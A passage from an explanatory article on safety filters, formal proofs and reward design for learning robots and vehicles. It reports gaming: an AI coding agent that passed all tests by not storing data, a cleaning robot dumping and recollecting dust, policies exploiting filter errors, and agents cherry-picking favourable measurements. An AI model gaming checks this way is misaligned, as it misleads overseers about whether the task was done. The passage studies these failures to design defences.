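The school buses were a harder case. A television station's video and the school districts' records made the problem public, and Waymo had updated its software by 17 November 2025. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) reports another alleged violation on 19 December, and at least 22 in Austin alone that school year. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after the company declared the fix complete. Waymo says it has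 received no citations since March. Even with a regulator, a well-funded company and cameras on the buses, one added rule took months to work, and NHTSA still has to establish whether the fix was adequate.

Learning from incidents works only if the first ones are survivable. Waymo could repair a dented car, but a software update cannot undo an injury. Reuters also reports that NHTSA opened a separate inquiry in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Learning from incidents also depends on someone noticing and reporting the harm. The Austin buses had cameras, but an office worker who avoids the corridor because the robot frightens her may never tell anyone, and nobody files an incident report about a compressor that fails two years early. A specification expanded in response to incidents will therefore tend to cover sudden, visible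 harms before gradual ones.

The world must also change slowly enough for people to react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility keeps improving if a person regularly replaces the proxy with one that covers the attributes that currently matter most, provided the robot wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too much between reviews. In the three-attribute example, the owner benefits while dust removal rises from 2 to 4 and loses after that. The owner has two weeks to correct the reward if dust removal rises one level a week, but only two hours if it rises one level an hour.

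Revising the safety specification also takes longer when the machine has a proof. A new rule about braking near people may need only a new constant, but a rule about varnish adds a variable to the model. If engineers compute the safety envelope on a grid, the extra variable may make the computation impractical.

### Faster search for omissions

More capable learners make this process less reliable because they find gaps sooner. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent assigned to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data under a name and returns it on request. The agent made it about six times faster by not storing the data. Because the test values were predictable, the program could regenerate them when asked, and it passed every correctness test. The researchers admit that they had not thought to include in the requirements that a store must store what its users supply.

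They argue that a human developer would probably have rejected this solution as absurd. An AI agent can generate and test candidates orders of magnitude faster than a person, and it learns more from each test about what the evaluator rewards. Their evidence comes from software, where a trial takes almost no time. A real robot needs a whole night to clean an office once, which makes the search much slower, but a simulator removes most of that delay. A policy could practise for the equivalent of ten thousand nights in simulation before it cleaned a real floor.

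Marklund and colleagues contrast a humanoid robot running an untrained network, which falls over and harms nobody, with a superintelligent robot maximising a random objective, which could change the world beyond recognition. They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent with a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, and that preventing this through the objective alone would require an impractical amount of information from the designer. An incident report adds very little information by the same measure, since learning which of a thousand equally likely omissions caused a failure supplies only about ten bits.

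The theorem by Marklund and colleagues assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy, which does not describe a cleaning robot or a driverless taxi. For such machines, correction after incidents still works as long as engineers can keep early deployments small and slow. They also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. A certified envelope limits a machine's capabilities only in the quantities that the specification lists. The office robot's envelope limits its speed near people but not how hard it scrubs.

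## How the pursuit of reward tests the proof's assumptions

A robot can recycle its dust, open the wrong drawer or wear through the varnish while every certified constraint holds. The proof's guarantee can also fail, because the proof describes a model of the machine, and the real machine may differ. Training on a task reward makes such differences more dangerous, because the actions that earn the most reward are often those for which the model leaves the least room for error.

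### What the theorem takes for granted

Hunt and colleagues prove that an agent behind their guard stays safe on any run that meets four assumptions. For the braking robot they come to this:

| | What the theorem assumes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The detector places every relevant object within a distance ε of its true position | It misses a glass door |
| Start and escape | The robot starts in a safe state, and safe actions always lead to states with another safe action | Someone switches it on as it rolls down a ramp |
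| Motion | The equations of motion allow for everything that can really happen | The floor is wet |
| Control | The model of the controller allows for every action the robot really takes | The motor rounds an approved 0.7 m/s² up to 1 |

The braking guard subtracts the sensor's assumed maximum error from the measured gap. This works only if the error stays within that limit for every object at every moment. A detector that is accurate on average can still exceed that limit. The researchers trained their detector on synthetic images made by pasting one picture of each object onto one background. That was enough for simple simulated scenes, but an office contains many more kinds of object.

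The assumption about motion is that the model includes every movement that actually happens. It may also include movements that never happen. For example, a model that allows any braking rate from 3 to 4 m/s² covers a robot that brakes at 3.5, but a model with a fixed rate of 4 does not.

Hunt and colleagues call the four assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems, but that depends partly on what the robot's policy does.

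### Weak brakes at the edge of the envelope

The braking robot moves at 3 m/s, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and decides every half second. The proof assumes it can brake at 4 m/s², but suppose worn pads reduce that to 3 m/s².

At a gap of just over 3.75 metres, the guard lets the robot accelerate at 2 m/s². In the next half second it covers 1.75 metres and reaches 4 m/s, with 2 metres left. The proof assumes brakes that would stop it in 2 metres. The real brakes need 4²/(2 × 3), or 2.67 metres, so the whole manoeuvre takes 4.42 metres instead of 3.75. The robot hits the obstacle at √(4² − 2 × 3 × 2), or 2 m/s.

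In general, a robot that starts braking at the edge of the envelope at speed v, with real brakes b instead of the assumed B, hits the obstacle at

v × √(1 − b/B)

Brakes that are a quarter too weak lead to a collision at half the original speed. The collision speed grows with the square root of the braking shortfall, so small errors matter more than one might expect. Brakes that are 1 percent too weak still lead to a collision at a tenth of the original speed.

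Suppose a policy cruises at 3 m/s and starts to brake 2.5 metres from the obstacle. It needs 1.5 metres to stop with worn pads, so it stops with a metre to spare. Any policy that keeps its gap to the obstacle at least a third longer than the assumed stopping distance is safe with these brakes, although the proof is equally wrong for all of them.

A reward for speed discourages the robot from keeping a gap larger than its stopping distance. If it earns a point per metre, braking earlier than necessary lowers its score. The quickest way to reach an obstacle and stop in front of it is to accelerate fully, then brake fully at the last possible moment. During full braking, the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the robot stays at the edge of the envelope until it stops. A policy that learns this leaves no margin on any approach. A thousand nights without a collision under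 a cautious policy are therefore weak evidence that a faster policy behind the same filter will avoid collisions.

Training can also steer a robot towards the places where the filter is wrong. Suppose the detector overestimates the distance to glass partitions by half a metre. The filter then lets the robot drive faster near glass than elsewhere, so the robot earns more reward per minute there. Unless the penalty for collisions outweighs this gain, training will favour routes along the glass. This can happen even if the policy has no information about the detector, because the higher reward is enough to reinforce those routes. Hunt and colleagues tested their guard with sensing errors inside the assumed bound, so their results don't show how strong this effect would be. They suggest applying methods from adversarial robustness, the study of inputs that make a network fail, to the detectors.

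A policy can even cause the fault. Braking at full force every few seconds wears the pads, so a robot trained for speed may reduce its maximum braking deceleration from 4 m/s² to 3 m/s² much sooner than the engineers expected when they chose the constant.

### Reliance on the filter

A policy that trains behind a filter may never learn to be safe on its own, because the filter hides the effects of its unsafe proposals. If the filter is perfect and always on, this does no harm.

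The more often a policy relies on an imperfect filter, the more often unsafe actions will get through. Suppose a filter misses one in every 100,000 unsafe actions. If a policy attempts ten unsafe actions a minute, it attempts 4,800 in an eight-hour night, and one gets through about every three weeks. At one attempt a night, that would happen about once every 270 years.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) measured this reliance. Run time assurance is the aerospace term for a safety filter. The researchers had tried to replicate published comparisons of safe-learning methods and found that some gave the safe method easier starting positions or better tuning. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. For their own study, they trained 880 agents under equal conditions, with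 ten random seeds for each set-up, and tested every final policy 100 times with and without the filter.

The tasks were to keep a pendulum upright and to dock a spacecraft, in two or three dimensions, under a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft nears its target. The table gives success rates for PPO, the standard algorithm that Hunt and colleagues also used, combined with a filter that simulates a backup manoeuvre.

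| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | yes | 89% | 92% |

Policies relied on the filter most clearly in two-dimensional docking without a penalty. When the researchers switched the filter off, the average return also fell, from 2.0 to −22.4. Docking or crashing changes the return by only one point, so most of this loss must come from penalties for speeding. The pendulum policies showed no reliance, probably because they already receive reward for staying upright, which the filter also enforces. The docking policies receive reward for getting closer, which conflicts with the speed limit.

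Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the filter. Whether an agent does so varies with the random seed, so one successful training run is weak evidence about the next. Dependence was less common with SAC, an algorithm that also learns from older data. Policies performed best without a filter if they had trained with one that switches to a backup controller at the last moment, based on an envelope computed in advance. Filters that make the smallest possible correction led to success earlier but needed more data to reach a high return. The researchers explain that a late switch leaves the agent more freedom to explore.

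### A drone that pushes against its limits

A policy that relies on the filter can perform worse even while the filter works, because repeatedly pushing against a limit can cause chattering, in which the machine jerks back and forth.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied this with a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0. In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds and earned up to one point per control step for staying close to the path. The permitted area was 5 percent smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would have taken the drone outside it. The safety filter planned 20 steps ahead and made the smallest correction that kept a safe plan available.

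The researchers tested three changes to ordinary training, alone and in combination:

- The filter corrects the policy's actions during training as well as afterwards.
- The policy loses reward for each correction.
- Every practice flight starts from a state in which the filter can find a safe plan.

The last change, a safe reset, deals with the assumption about starting states. The program draws a random state, uses the filter to look for a safe plan, and draws again if there is none. This made learning noticeably faster, because the policy no longer trained on flights that were bound to fail.

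With all three changes, 0.22 percent of training steps broke a limit, compared with 82.8 percent without any of them and 67.0 percent with the best ordinary penalty for violations. In tests with the filter on, training with all three changes raised the return by up to 7.3 percent over plain training and 2.0 percent over the best ordinary penalty. It also reduced sudden changes in the commands by up to 75 percent from plain training. Each training step took five times as long, but combining filtered actions with safe resets brought policies to 80 percent of their final return ten times faster.

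All the policies broke the limits when the researchers removed the filter, including those that had lost reward for corrections. The researchers advise leaving the filter in place. *Learning When to Act* (2026) likewise treats some reliance on the filter as useful. Its controllers also choose how long to wait before the next control update, and removing the filter and its penalty shortened the average wait on all three test tasks, by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84.

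On a real drone with a simpler flight path, the modified training raised the return by up to 20 percent over plain training. It raised the return by at most 1.5 percent over training with an ordinary penalty for violations, and it made the commands 7 percent rougher. An ordinary penalty may therefore be nearly as good on an easy task, although it allowed five times as many violations in training.

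### What a correction penalty does to the task reward

The penalty that worked best for Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues grows with the square of the correction:

training reward = task reward − α × (proposed action − executed action)²

In the earlier training example, the braking robot proposes +2, executes +0.72 and earns 1.59 points. With α = 1, the penalty is the square of the 1.28 correction, or 1.64, which leaves the robot with −0.05 points. Proposing +0.72 would earn the full 1.59. The penalty also makes proposals of +1.5 and +2 score differently, which gives the learning algorithm a direction for improvement that it would otherwise lack.

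In principle, this leaves the best behaviour unchanged, because a policy could directly propose whatever the filter would make the robot do and incur no penalty. In practice, the penalty changes the task because many algorithms randomly vary their proposals while they learn. If a policy's proposals are centred on the limit with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², half of them exceed it. With α = 10, the policy loses 0.45 points per step on average, more than a quarter of its reward for moving. It can reduce this loss by staying further from the limit.

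That extra distance protects the robot if its brakes are weaker than the proof assumed, but it slows the robot down. The researchers tried four values of α, from 0.1 to 100, and the return was highest at 1. Larger values made the commands smoother. The designer must therefore choose this weight too, much like the weight on a crash penalty, but a poor choice of α reduces performance while the filter still prevents the crash.

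The right weight also depends on the filter. If the braking robot's filter replaces +2 with an emergency stop at −4 instead of the nearest safe action, the correction is 6 and its square is 36. With α = 1, the penalty for one intervention then exceeds the reward from more than twenty steps of driving.

A correction penalty does not discourage a hack inside the envelope, because the filter has nothing to correct. It can even make such a hack more rewarding relative to the intended behaviour. Proper cleaning takes the office robot close to chair legs and walls, where the filter often intervenes. Dumping dust and collecting it again in the middle of an empty room needs no corrections. If the penalty deducts 20 points a night from proper cleaning and none from dumping, the hack's score rises by 20 points relative to that of proper cleaning.

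### Training a policy to respect the barrier

Some designers want a policy that stays safe after they remove the filter. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combines a filter based on a control barrier function with a penalty during training. One part of the penalty depends on how much a proposed action violates the barrier condition, and the other grows with the distance between the proposed action and the filter's action.

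They first tested the method on a simulated robot that crosses a flat area with randomly placed obstacles. Each success rate comes from 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

A policy trained with only the filter did worse without it than a policy that had never had one. Adding the penalty removed most of this reliance on the filter. But the penalty alone achieved nearly the same result, and the difference of 0.8 percentage points could easily be chance. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training and sped up learning. When the researchers added random disturbances to the motion and tested without the filter, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded in 91.7 percent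 of layouts, compared with 87.6 percent for the policy trained with the penalty alone.

The penalty changes the task reward considerably. In this experiment, the robot earns at most 20 points per step for progress towards the goal and one point for reaching it. The second part of the penalty alone deducts 63 points for a proposal that differs from the safe velocity by 0.5. When the task reward conflicts with agreement with the filter, training therefore optimises mainly for agreement.

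Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid and ran it without a filter, because noisy position estimates and limited computing power make a filter hard to run on such a robot. It walked around obstacles even when the operator's command would have led to a collision, and it climbed steps 30 centimetres high. The robot caught its feet on those steps when it used a policy without the method.

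These demonstrations are impressive, but they don't replace the proof. Without the filter, the simulated robot still failed in about one layout in 14. The paper's theorem applies to a filtered robot whose velocity changes instantly on command, and it holds up to an error that shrinks with the time step. A walking humanoid needs time to stop, so the model omits the braking distance that mattered most for the wheeled robot. In the simulated test, training with both parts and keeping the filter on gave the best result. An engineer who does this can also treat frequent interventions as a warning, since a policy that has learned the barrier should rarely need the filter.

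### Checking the model while the machine runs

A filter checks whether an action is safe according to the model, but not whether the model is accurate. Hunt and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Fulton and Platzer, that adds a model monitor. After each control cycle, the monitor compares what happened with what the equations allow for the previous state and action. As long as every comparison succeeds, the theorem guarantees that the machine has stayed safe. Hunt and colleagues' own system has no such monitor.

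A monitor can detect that the robot with worn pads is braking too weakly, but not early enough for it to stop in time. The robot starts to brake at 4 m/s with 2 metres left. The model predicts that it will slow to 2 m/s in half a second. The real robot is still moving at 2.5 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm. By then the gap is 37.5 centimetres, and the robot needs more than a metre to stop.

An earlier test would have been more useful. The robot could brake hard in an empty corridor at the start of each night, and every ordinary stop would provide another measurement. These measurements would detect gradual wear, but not a patch of oil in front of the obstacle. Here, too, a policy that keeps a wide gap is safer, because the robot has room left when the alarm comes.

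The simplest defence is a wider margin. If the engineers prove the guard for braking at 3 m/s², the robot with worn pads is safe again. But it then needs a gap of 4.42 metres, instead of 3.75, before it may accelerate at 2 m/s². At a gap of 3 metres, where the old guard allowed about 0.72 m/s², the new one allows no acceleration at all. These tighter limits apply every night, even when the brakes are new.

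Engineers therefore have a reason to choose margins that don't cover every error. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how far their real drone strayed from the model's predictions. The largest error was 0.127, but because there were many outliers, they set the filter's bound at 0.052, the average error plus three standard deviations. They also softened the limits so that the filter could exceed them slightly, with a penalty, when it found no plan that met them all. Both choices made the flights practical, but the theorem behind the filter requires a bound that covers every error, and some of the errors they measured exceeded theirs.

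### Shields that learn the machine's limits

The adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues tighten their bounds as measurements come in. Each shield has a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designer will accept. Each time the shield tightens a bound, it uses part of this budget to cover the chance that noise has made the new bound wrong.

Suppose the robot's true braking rate is 3 m/s² and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². To keep the probability of overestimating the rate to at most one in ten million, the shield must subtract 5.2 standard deviations. With a single measurement, it can guarantee only about 1.96 m/s². Averaging 20 measurements reduces the error enough to raise the guaranteed rate to about 2.77 m/s².

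A learning agent decides which measurements to combine and when to use the budget. The reward can bias these choices, because an agent rewarded for speed benefits when the shield overestimates the brakes. If the agent could pick the most favourable of the 20 measurements, it would report a rate of about 3.37 on average. Feng and colleagues prevent this by hiding the measured values from the agent until it has chosen, and by not reusing a measurement in a later control cycle. They compare the forbidden behaviour to p-hacking, in which a researcher reports only the tests that gave the desired result.

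They compared adaptive shields with fixed ones, which keep the widest margins throughout, and with no shield. The table gives average returns after training with three random seeds.

| Task | No shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a fixed hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
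| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash. The fixed shield reduced the return by between a third and two fifths in the train and aircraft tasks, and the adaptive shield recovered between about half and nearly all of that loss. The extra computation took at most 15 percent of training time. In the river task, the robot starts without the bridge's location, so the fixed shield never let it cross. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. The pursuit of reward helped the proof here, because the robot could earn more only by first collecting the information the shield required.

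The guarantee still depends on assumptions, though weaker ones. The noise must follow the distribution in the model, and any quantity the model treats as constant must stay constant. Bounds on such a quantity only tighten during a run. If the robot measures its braking on a dry floor and someone then mops the corridor, the shield keeps the dry-floor bound. It could then allow actions that a fixed shield designed for wet floors would block.

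Feng and colleagues handle a similar problem for trains on tracks of unknown slope. Their model limits how quickly the slope can change along the track, and the shield widens its margin as the train moves away from the last measurement. An engineer could treat a floor's grip in the same way, but would first have to know how sharply grip can change from one metre to the next, and it changes abruptly at the edge of a puddle.

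## Ways to check or restrain the task reward

Wider margins and better measurements help keep the safety proof valid, but they don't stop a cleaning robot from dumping its dust and collecting it again for more reward. To prevent that, engineers have to change the part of the controller that handles the task. They can define part of the task formally, keep the policy close to behaviour they trust, correct or discount the reward, or extend the formal model to include the machine's surroundings.

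### From a sentence to a reward

Suppose an office has two rooms, A and B, and the robot should visit every room and then dock. Engineers can express this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about events over time. Let a mean that the robot is in room A, b that it is in room B, and d that it is on its dock. F means "now or at some later time", and ∧ means "and". The formula is

F(a ∧ F d) ∧ F(b ∧ F d)

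The robot must visit room A and dock afterwards, and it must visit room B and dock afterwards. At least one docking therefore comes after both visits.

A program can translate this formula into a finite automaton, which consists of stages and the events that lead from one stage to another. A reward machine is an automaton that also pays a reward at each change of stage. The robot starts with nothing visited:

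| Stage | Robot enters A | Robot enters B | Robot docks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing visited | A visited, 1 point | B visited, 1 point | no change |
| A visited | no change | Both visited, 1 point | no change |
| B visited | Both visited, 1 point | no change | no change |
| Both visited | no change | no change | Finished, 10 points |

The robot earns a point the first time it enters room A and nothing for later entries, so the reward depends on the robot's history. The program therefore adds the current stage to the robot's state, which lets ordinary learning algorithms use the reward. Because no event leads back to an earlier stage, the robot can't collect the same progress reward repeatedly by driving in and out of room A, and it can't earn more than 12 points in total.

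The designer could instead give one point for finishing and nothing else. Without discounting, the expected return then equals the probability that the robot satisfies the formula. Discounting breaks this equality. With γ = 0.99, a route that succeeds 90 percent of the time and takes 50 steps has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.54. A route that succeeds 99 percent of the time and takes 100 steps has an expected return of only 0.36, so training would lead the robot to take the less reliable route.

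### Proving that the robot arrives

A reward machine defines the goal but doesn't prove that a trained policy reaches it. A reach-avoid proof shows that the controlled system reaches a target set without entering a forbidden state. Proving that it avoids forbidden states requires an invariant, as in the braking proof. Proving that it reaches the target requires a quantity that cannot fall below zero and that shrinks by at least a fixed amount at every step until the system gets there.

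For the office robot, this quantity could be the length of the remaining route. If the legs from the dock to A, from A to B and from B back to the dock measure 10, 15 and 15 metres, the quantity starts at 40 metres. If a proof shows that the robot covers at least 0.1 metres of the route in every half-second step, the robot finishes within 400 steps, or 200 seconds. Someone standing in the corridor would invalidate this proof, so the engineer must also assume a limit on how long people block the way.

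If the motion is partly random, the engineer can look for a reach-avoid supermartingale. This is a function M of the state that is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and is at least 100 in every forbidden state. Until the robot reaches the target or M reaches 100, M must fall on average by at least a fixed amount per step. A non-negative quantity that never grows on average has at most a 1 percent chance of rising from 1 to 100. M also cannot keep falling on average forever, because it is never negative, so the robot reaches the target safely with a probability of at least 99 percent.

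These proofs take more work than a collision proof. The braking theorem covers every policy behind the filter, including one that never moves the robot. A reach-avoid proof must also show that the robot arrives, so it has to cover a particular policy or a filter that forces progress. The model also has to include the stages of the task. Ten rooms, each visited or not, give 1,024 combinations, and the final stage brings the total to 1,025. If the 159-million-point race-car grid of Wang and colleagues needed a copy for each stage, it would grow to about 163 billion points.

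### What the symbols leave out

Whether the robot is in room A depends only on its position, which it already measures to avoid collisions. If a is replaced with c, meaning "room A is clean", the automaton and the proof can stay the same, but a dirt sensor determines when c is true. In Osei's gridworld, the sensor counted every square that did not look dirty. With that sensor, covering the dirt with a rug would move the automaton to the next stage.

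The automaton can also magnify small sensor errors, because it moves on at the first positive reading. Suppose the sensor wrongly reports a dirty room as clean in 5 percent of readings, and these errors are independent. A robot that takes 60 readings of a dirty room has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one false "clean". Requiring several positive readings in a row would help against random errors, but not against dirt hidden under the rug, which the sensor would miss every time.

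The formula can also be wrong. With "clean" in place of "visited", the formula above accepts a robot that cleans room A and then drags dirt back into it from room B. Requiring both rooms to be clean at the moment of docking fixes this, but still sets no deadline. A stricter rule, that the robot must not dock until it has visited both rooms, fails immediately because the robot starts the night on its dock. All three are plausible translations of nearly the same English sentence, and a proof checker can't determine which one the owner meant.

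### Staying close to a trusted policy

Engineers can also limit optimisation without specifying the task in more detail. One way is to stop training early, before the policy over-optimises the proxy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy departs from a reference policy, such as the current controller or a policy trained to imitate human drivers. They count a policy as reward hacking if optimising the proxy reward leaves it with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

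The method assumes that the proxy and the true reward correlate over the states and actions the reference policy visits, as average speed and commute time did in ordinary human traffic. Training can break this correlation by taking the machine into situations the reference policy rarely creates.

The penalty measures this departure with the χ² divergence, which compares how often the two policies visit each state and action. If μ is the new policy's share of visits and μ₀ the reference policy's, then

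χ² = Σ μ²/μ₀ − 1

Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where each gain is relative to the reference policy and in standard deviations of that reward.

Suppose human drivers spend 0.1 percent of their time stopped on a ramp, and r is 0.8. If a new policy raises this to 0.2 percent and changes nothing else, χ² is about 0.001, and any proxy gain above 0.02 standard deviations guarantees a gain in true reward. If the policy instead spends 30 percent of the time stopped there, χ² is about 89, and the guarantee requires a proxy gain of more than 5.7 standard deviations.

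Developers of chatbots usually penalise differences in action probabilities instead. A chatbot's whole reply counts as one action, so the two kinds of penalty coincide. In physical control they can differ greatly, as with the insulin policy whose slightly smaller doses added up. If the shortfall in each five-minute dose raised blood glucose by 0.5 mg/dL and nothing offset it, glucose would rise by 144 mg/dL in a day. A penalty on action probabilities would stay small, but a penalty on visit counts would grow as glucose left the reference policy's usual range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in general.

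The comparison of penalties used the traffic, COVID-19 and insulin simulators and a small gridworld. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | COVID-19 | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
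|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 2.4 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 5.9 |
| χ² penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.3 | −74.8 | 6.2 |
| χ² penalty on visit counts | −1.15 | −11.2 | −47.6 | 9.2 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.7 | −43.4 | 8.5 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that the proxy caused on its own. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the visit-count penalty also closed about 85 percent of the gap between the reference policy and the policy trained on the true reward, but it closed only 11 percent in the COVID-19 task.

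These figures are for the best of several penalty strengths, chosen using the true reward, which a designer normally can't measure. The theory gives a formula for the strength, but it depends on r, which is also unknown. The visit counts are estimates too. A neural network learns to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, and the program derives the penalty from its output.

The method's main advantage is that nobody has to foresee the hack. If the reference policy for the office robot opens its dust flap only over the bin, the method heavily penalises opening it elsewhere. But it penalises useful behaviour just as heavily if the reference policy never shows it, and the engineer first needs a reference policy that does the job reasonably well.

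### Repairing the reward from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues address the case where the reference policy is too poor to stay close to. They keep the hand-written proxy and learn a correction that the program adds to it. Their algorithm, Preference-Based Reward Repair, repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record runs of that policy and of the reference policy.
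3. Ask a person which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit a correction to all the answers so far and add it to the original proxy.

Many corrections would fit the answers, so the algorithm favors small, specific ones. It keeps the correction close to zero for pairs the proxy already ranked correctly. When the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the algorithm lowers the worse run's reward and changes the better run's reward as little as possible.

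In the earlier example, the honest office robot scores 300 points a night and the dumping robot scores 9,600. Suppose the dumping robot dumps its dust once a minute, or 480 times a night. A correction of −20 points each time the flap opens away from the bin reduces its score to zero and leaves the honest robot's score unchanged. The comparison with a reference policy matters because a person who saw two runs of the dumping robot could only choose between two hacks.

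The researchers tested the algorithm in the same four simulators, with three random seeds. Policies trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference policy in all four. After two rounds of repair, the algorithm clearly outperformed every alternative except in the traffic simulator, where it tied with a method that learned a whole reward from comparisons. Replacing the specific corrections with the standard way of fitting preferences made the results less stable and lowered the true reward.

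However, a program, rather than a person, generated the answers from the true reward, with some random errors. In the insulin task, a doctor would have to repeatedly compare two records, each covering 20 days of treatment (5,760 five-minute steps). Longer training on the repaired insulin reward eventually made the policy worse, so the repair had not removed every flaw that training could exploit.

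Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it performs at least as well as the reference policy. The theorem assumes error-free judgements based on how far each run falls short of the best possible behaviour. Their simulated judges made errors and compared total rewards, so the experiments don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

A safety filter would help here because the algorithm can correct a hack only after some policy has tried it. With a certified envelope, the office robot could try dumping its dust on a real floor without hitting anything.

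### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha proposes to trust the reward less where estimates of it disagree. Several networks estimate the long-run value of each action, and several annotators rate its reward. The agent then chooses the action with the highest score:

score = average value / (1 + λ × (α × disagreement between networks + β × disagreement between annotators))

Disagreement here means standard deviation. With λ = 5 and α = β = 0.5, an action worth 10 scores 6.7 if disagreement is 0.1 among the networks and 0.1 among the annotators. An action worth 12 scores only 1.8 if those figures are 0.2 and 2.

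The main tests used grids with trap squares that raise the observed reward but lower the true one. On the largest grid, the method made 274 visits to traps in the last 100 episodes, 93.6 percent fewer than the 4,290 made by a standard algorithm. A constrained method, CPO, made about as many visits as the standard algorithm. Measuring the disagreement without using it in the score barely helped.

This is weak evidence about real rewards. The annotators were three short programs, and Singha made one rate the traps at random and another rate them as moderately attractive, so they disagreed exactly where the reward was wrong. Real judges can agree on a mistake, and if every annotator sees a spotless floor with a rug on it, they have no disagreement for the method to discount further.

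Some of the reported figures also conflict. Another table gives different counts of trap visits, 141 and 10, for the same grid size and final stretch of training. The gap between observed and true return is reported as 3.2, but the returns listed beside it are 9.1 and −4.0, which differ by 13.1. With that difference, the gap would have fallen from 77.6 by 83 percent, not the reported 96 percent.

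The formula also has a problem when a plant's reward is a negative cost, because dividing a negative value by a larger number brings it closer to zero. An action worth −10 scores −6.7 when the estimates nearly agree and −1.5 when they strongly disagree, so the agent would favour the action whose estimates disagree most. Singha proves that the score behaves sensibly only for values of zero or more. A controller that minimises energy use would need a different form of the discount.

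### A formal model of the surroundings

The most ambitious proposal is to make the proof cover much more of the world. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme with this aim. The programme's original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a "gatekeeper" that is much broader than the runtime filter of the same name. AI systems would help experts write a mathematical model of everything relevant to a task, and specifications of safety "as well as of task success". Other AI systems would search for proofs that the probability of harm stays below a limit, and a small, trusted program would check those proofs. A backup policy would take over when the main policy failed verification.

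One proposed specification limits the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A controller that does nothing always meets this specification, so the plan also needs a definition of success. Dalrymple lists reach-avoid supermartingales as one kind of proof.

The plan's possible demonstrations included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and controlling robots around people. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams began work on methods for such applications. As an example of the work involved in formalising a single industry, one team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes, according to the programme's website, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

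Dalrymple has since stopped the programme's machine-learning part because he expected general AI models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, as he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). In a new version of *Safeguarded AI* from May 2026, Ammann says that the programme moved the £18 million for that part to tools for modelling and proof, and that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of physical applications and is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, so for now the programme is less likely to test a gatekeeper on a physical task. The first-round projects continue to their scheduled end, and Ammann still names energy, transport and medical devices as later goals.

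### Can such a model contain what people want?

Supporters argue that proofs leave less room for exploitation than tests do. Dalrymple says in the ARIA interview that feedback from a trusted proof checker is much harder to hack, because a program must be correct in all cases, not just the tested ones. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes extracting a program from a neural network that had learned to add and proving that it adds any numbers correctly. He concludes that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. But cleaning, unlike addition, has no exact definition, and the office robot can still dump its dust even though the braking guard holds in all cases.

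Critics doubt that anyone can write the necessary models. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that accurate data about starting conditions would be very hard to obtain. Zac Hatfield-Dodds writes in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biology some proposals require would be comparable to a thousand years of progress. He welcomes AI-built tools with formal proofs, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

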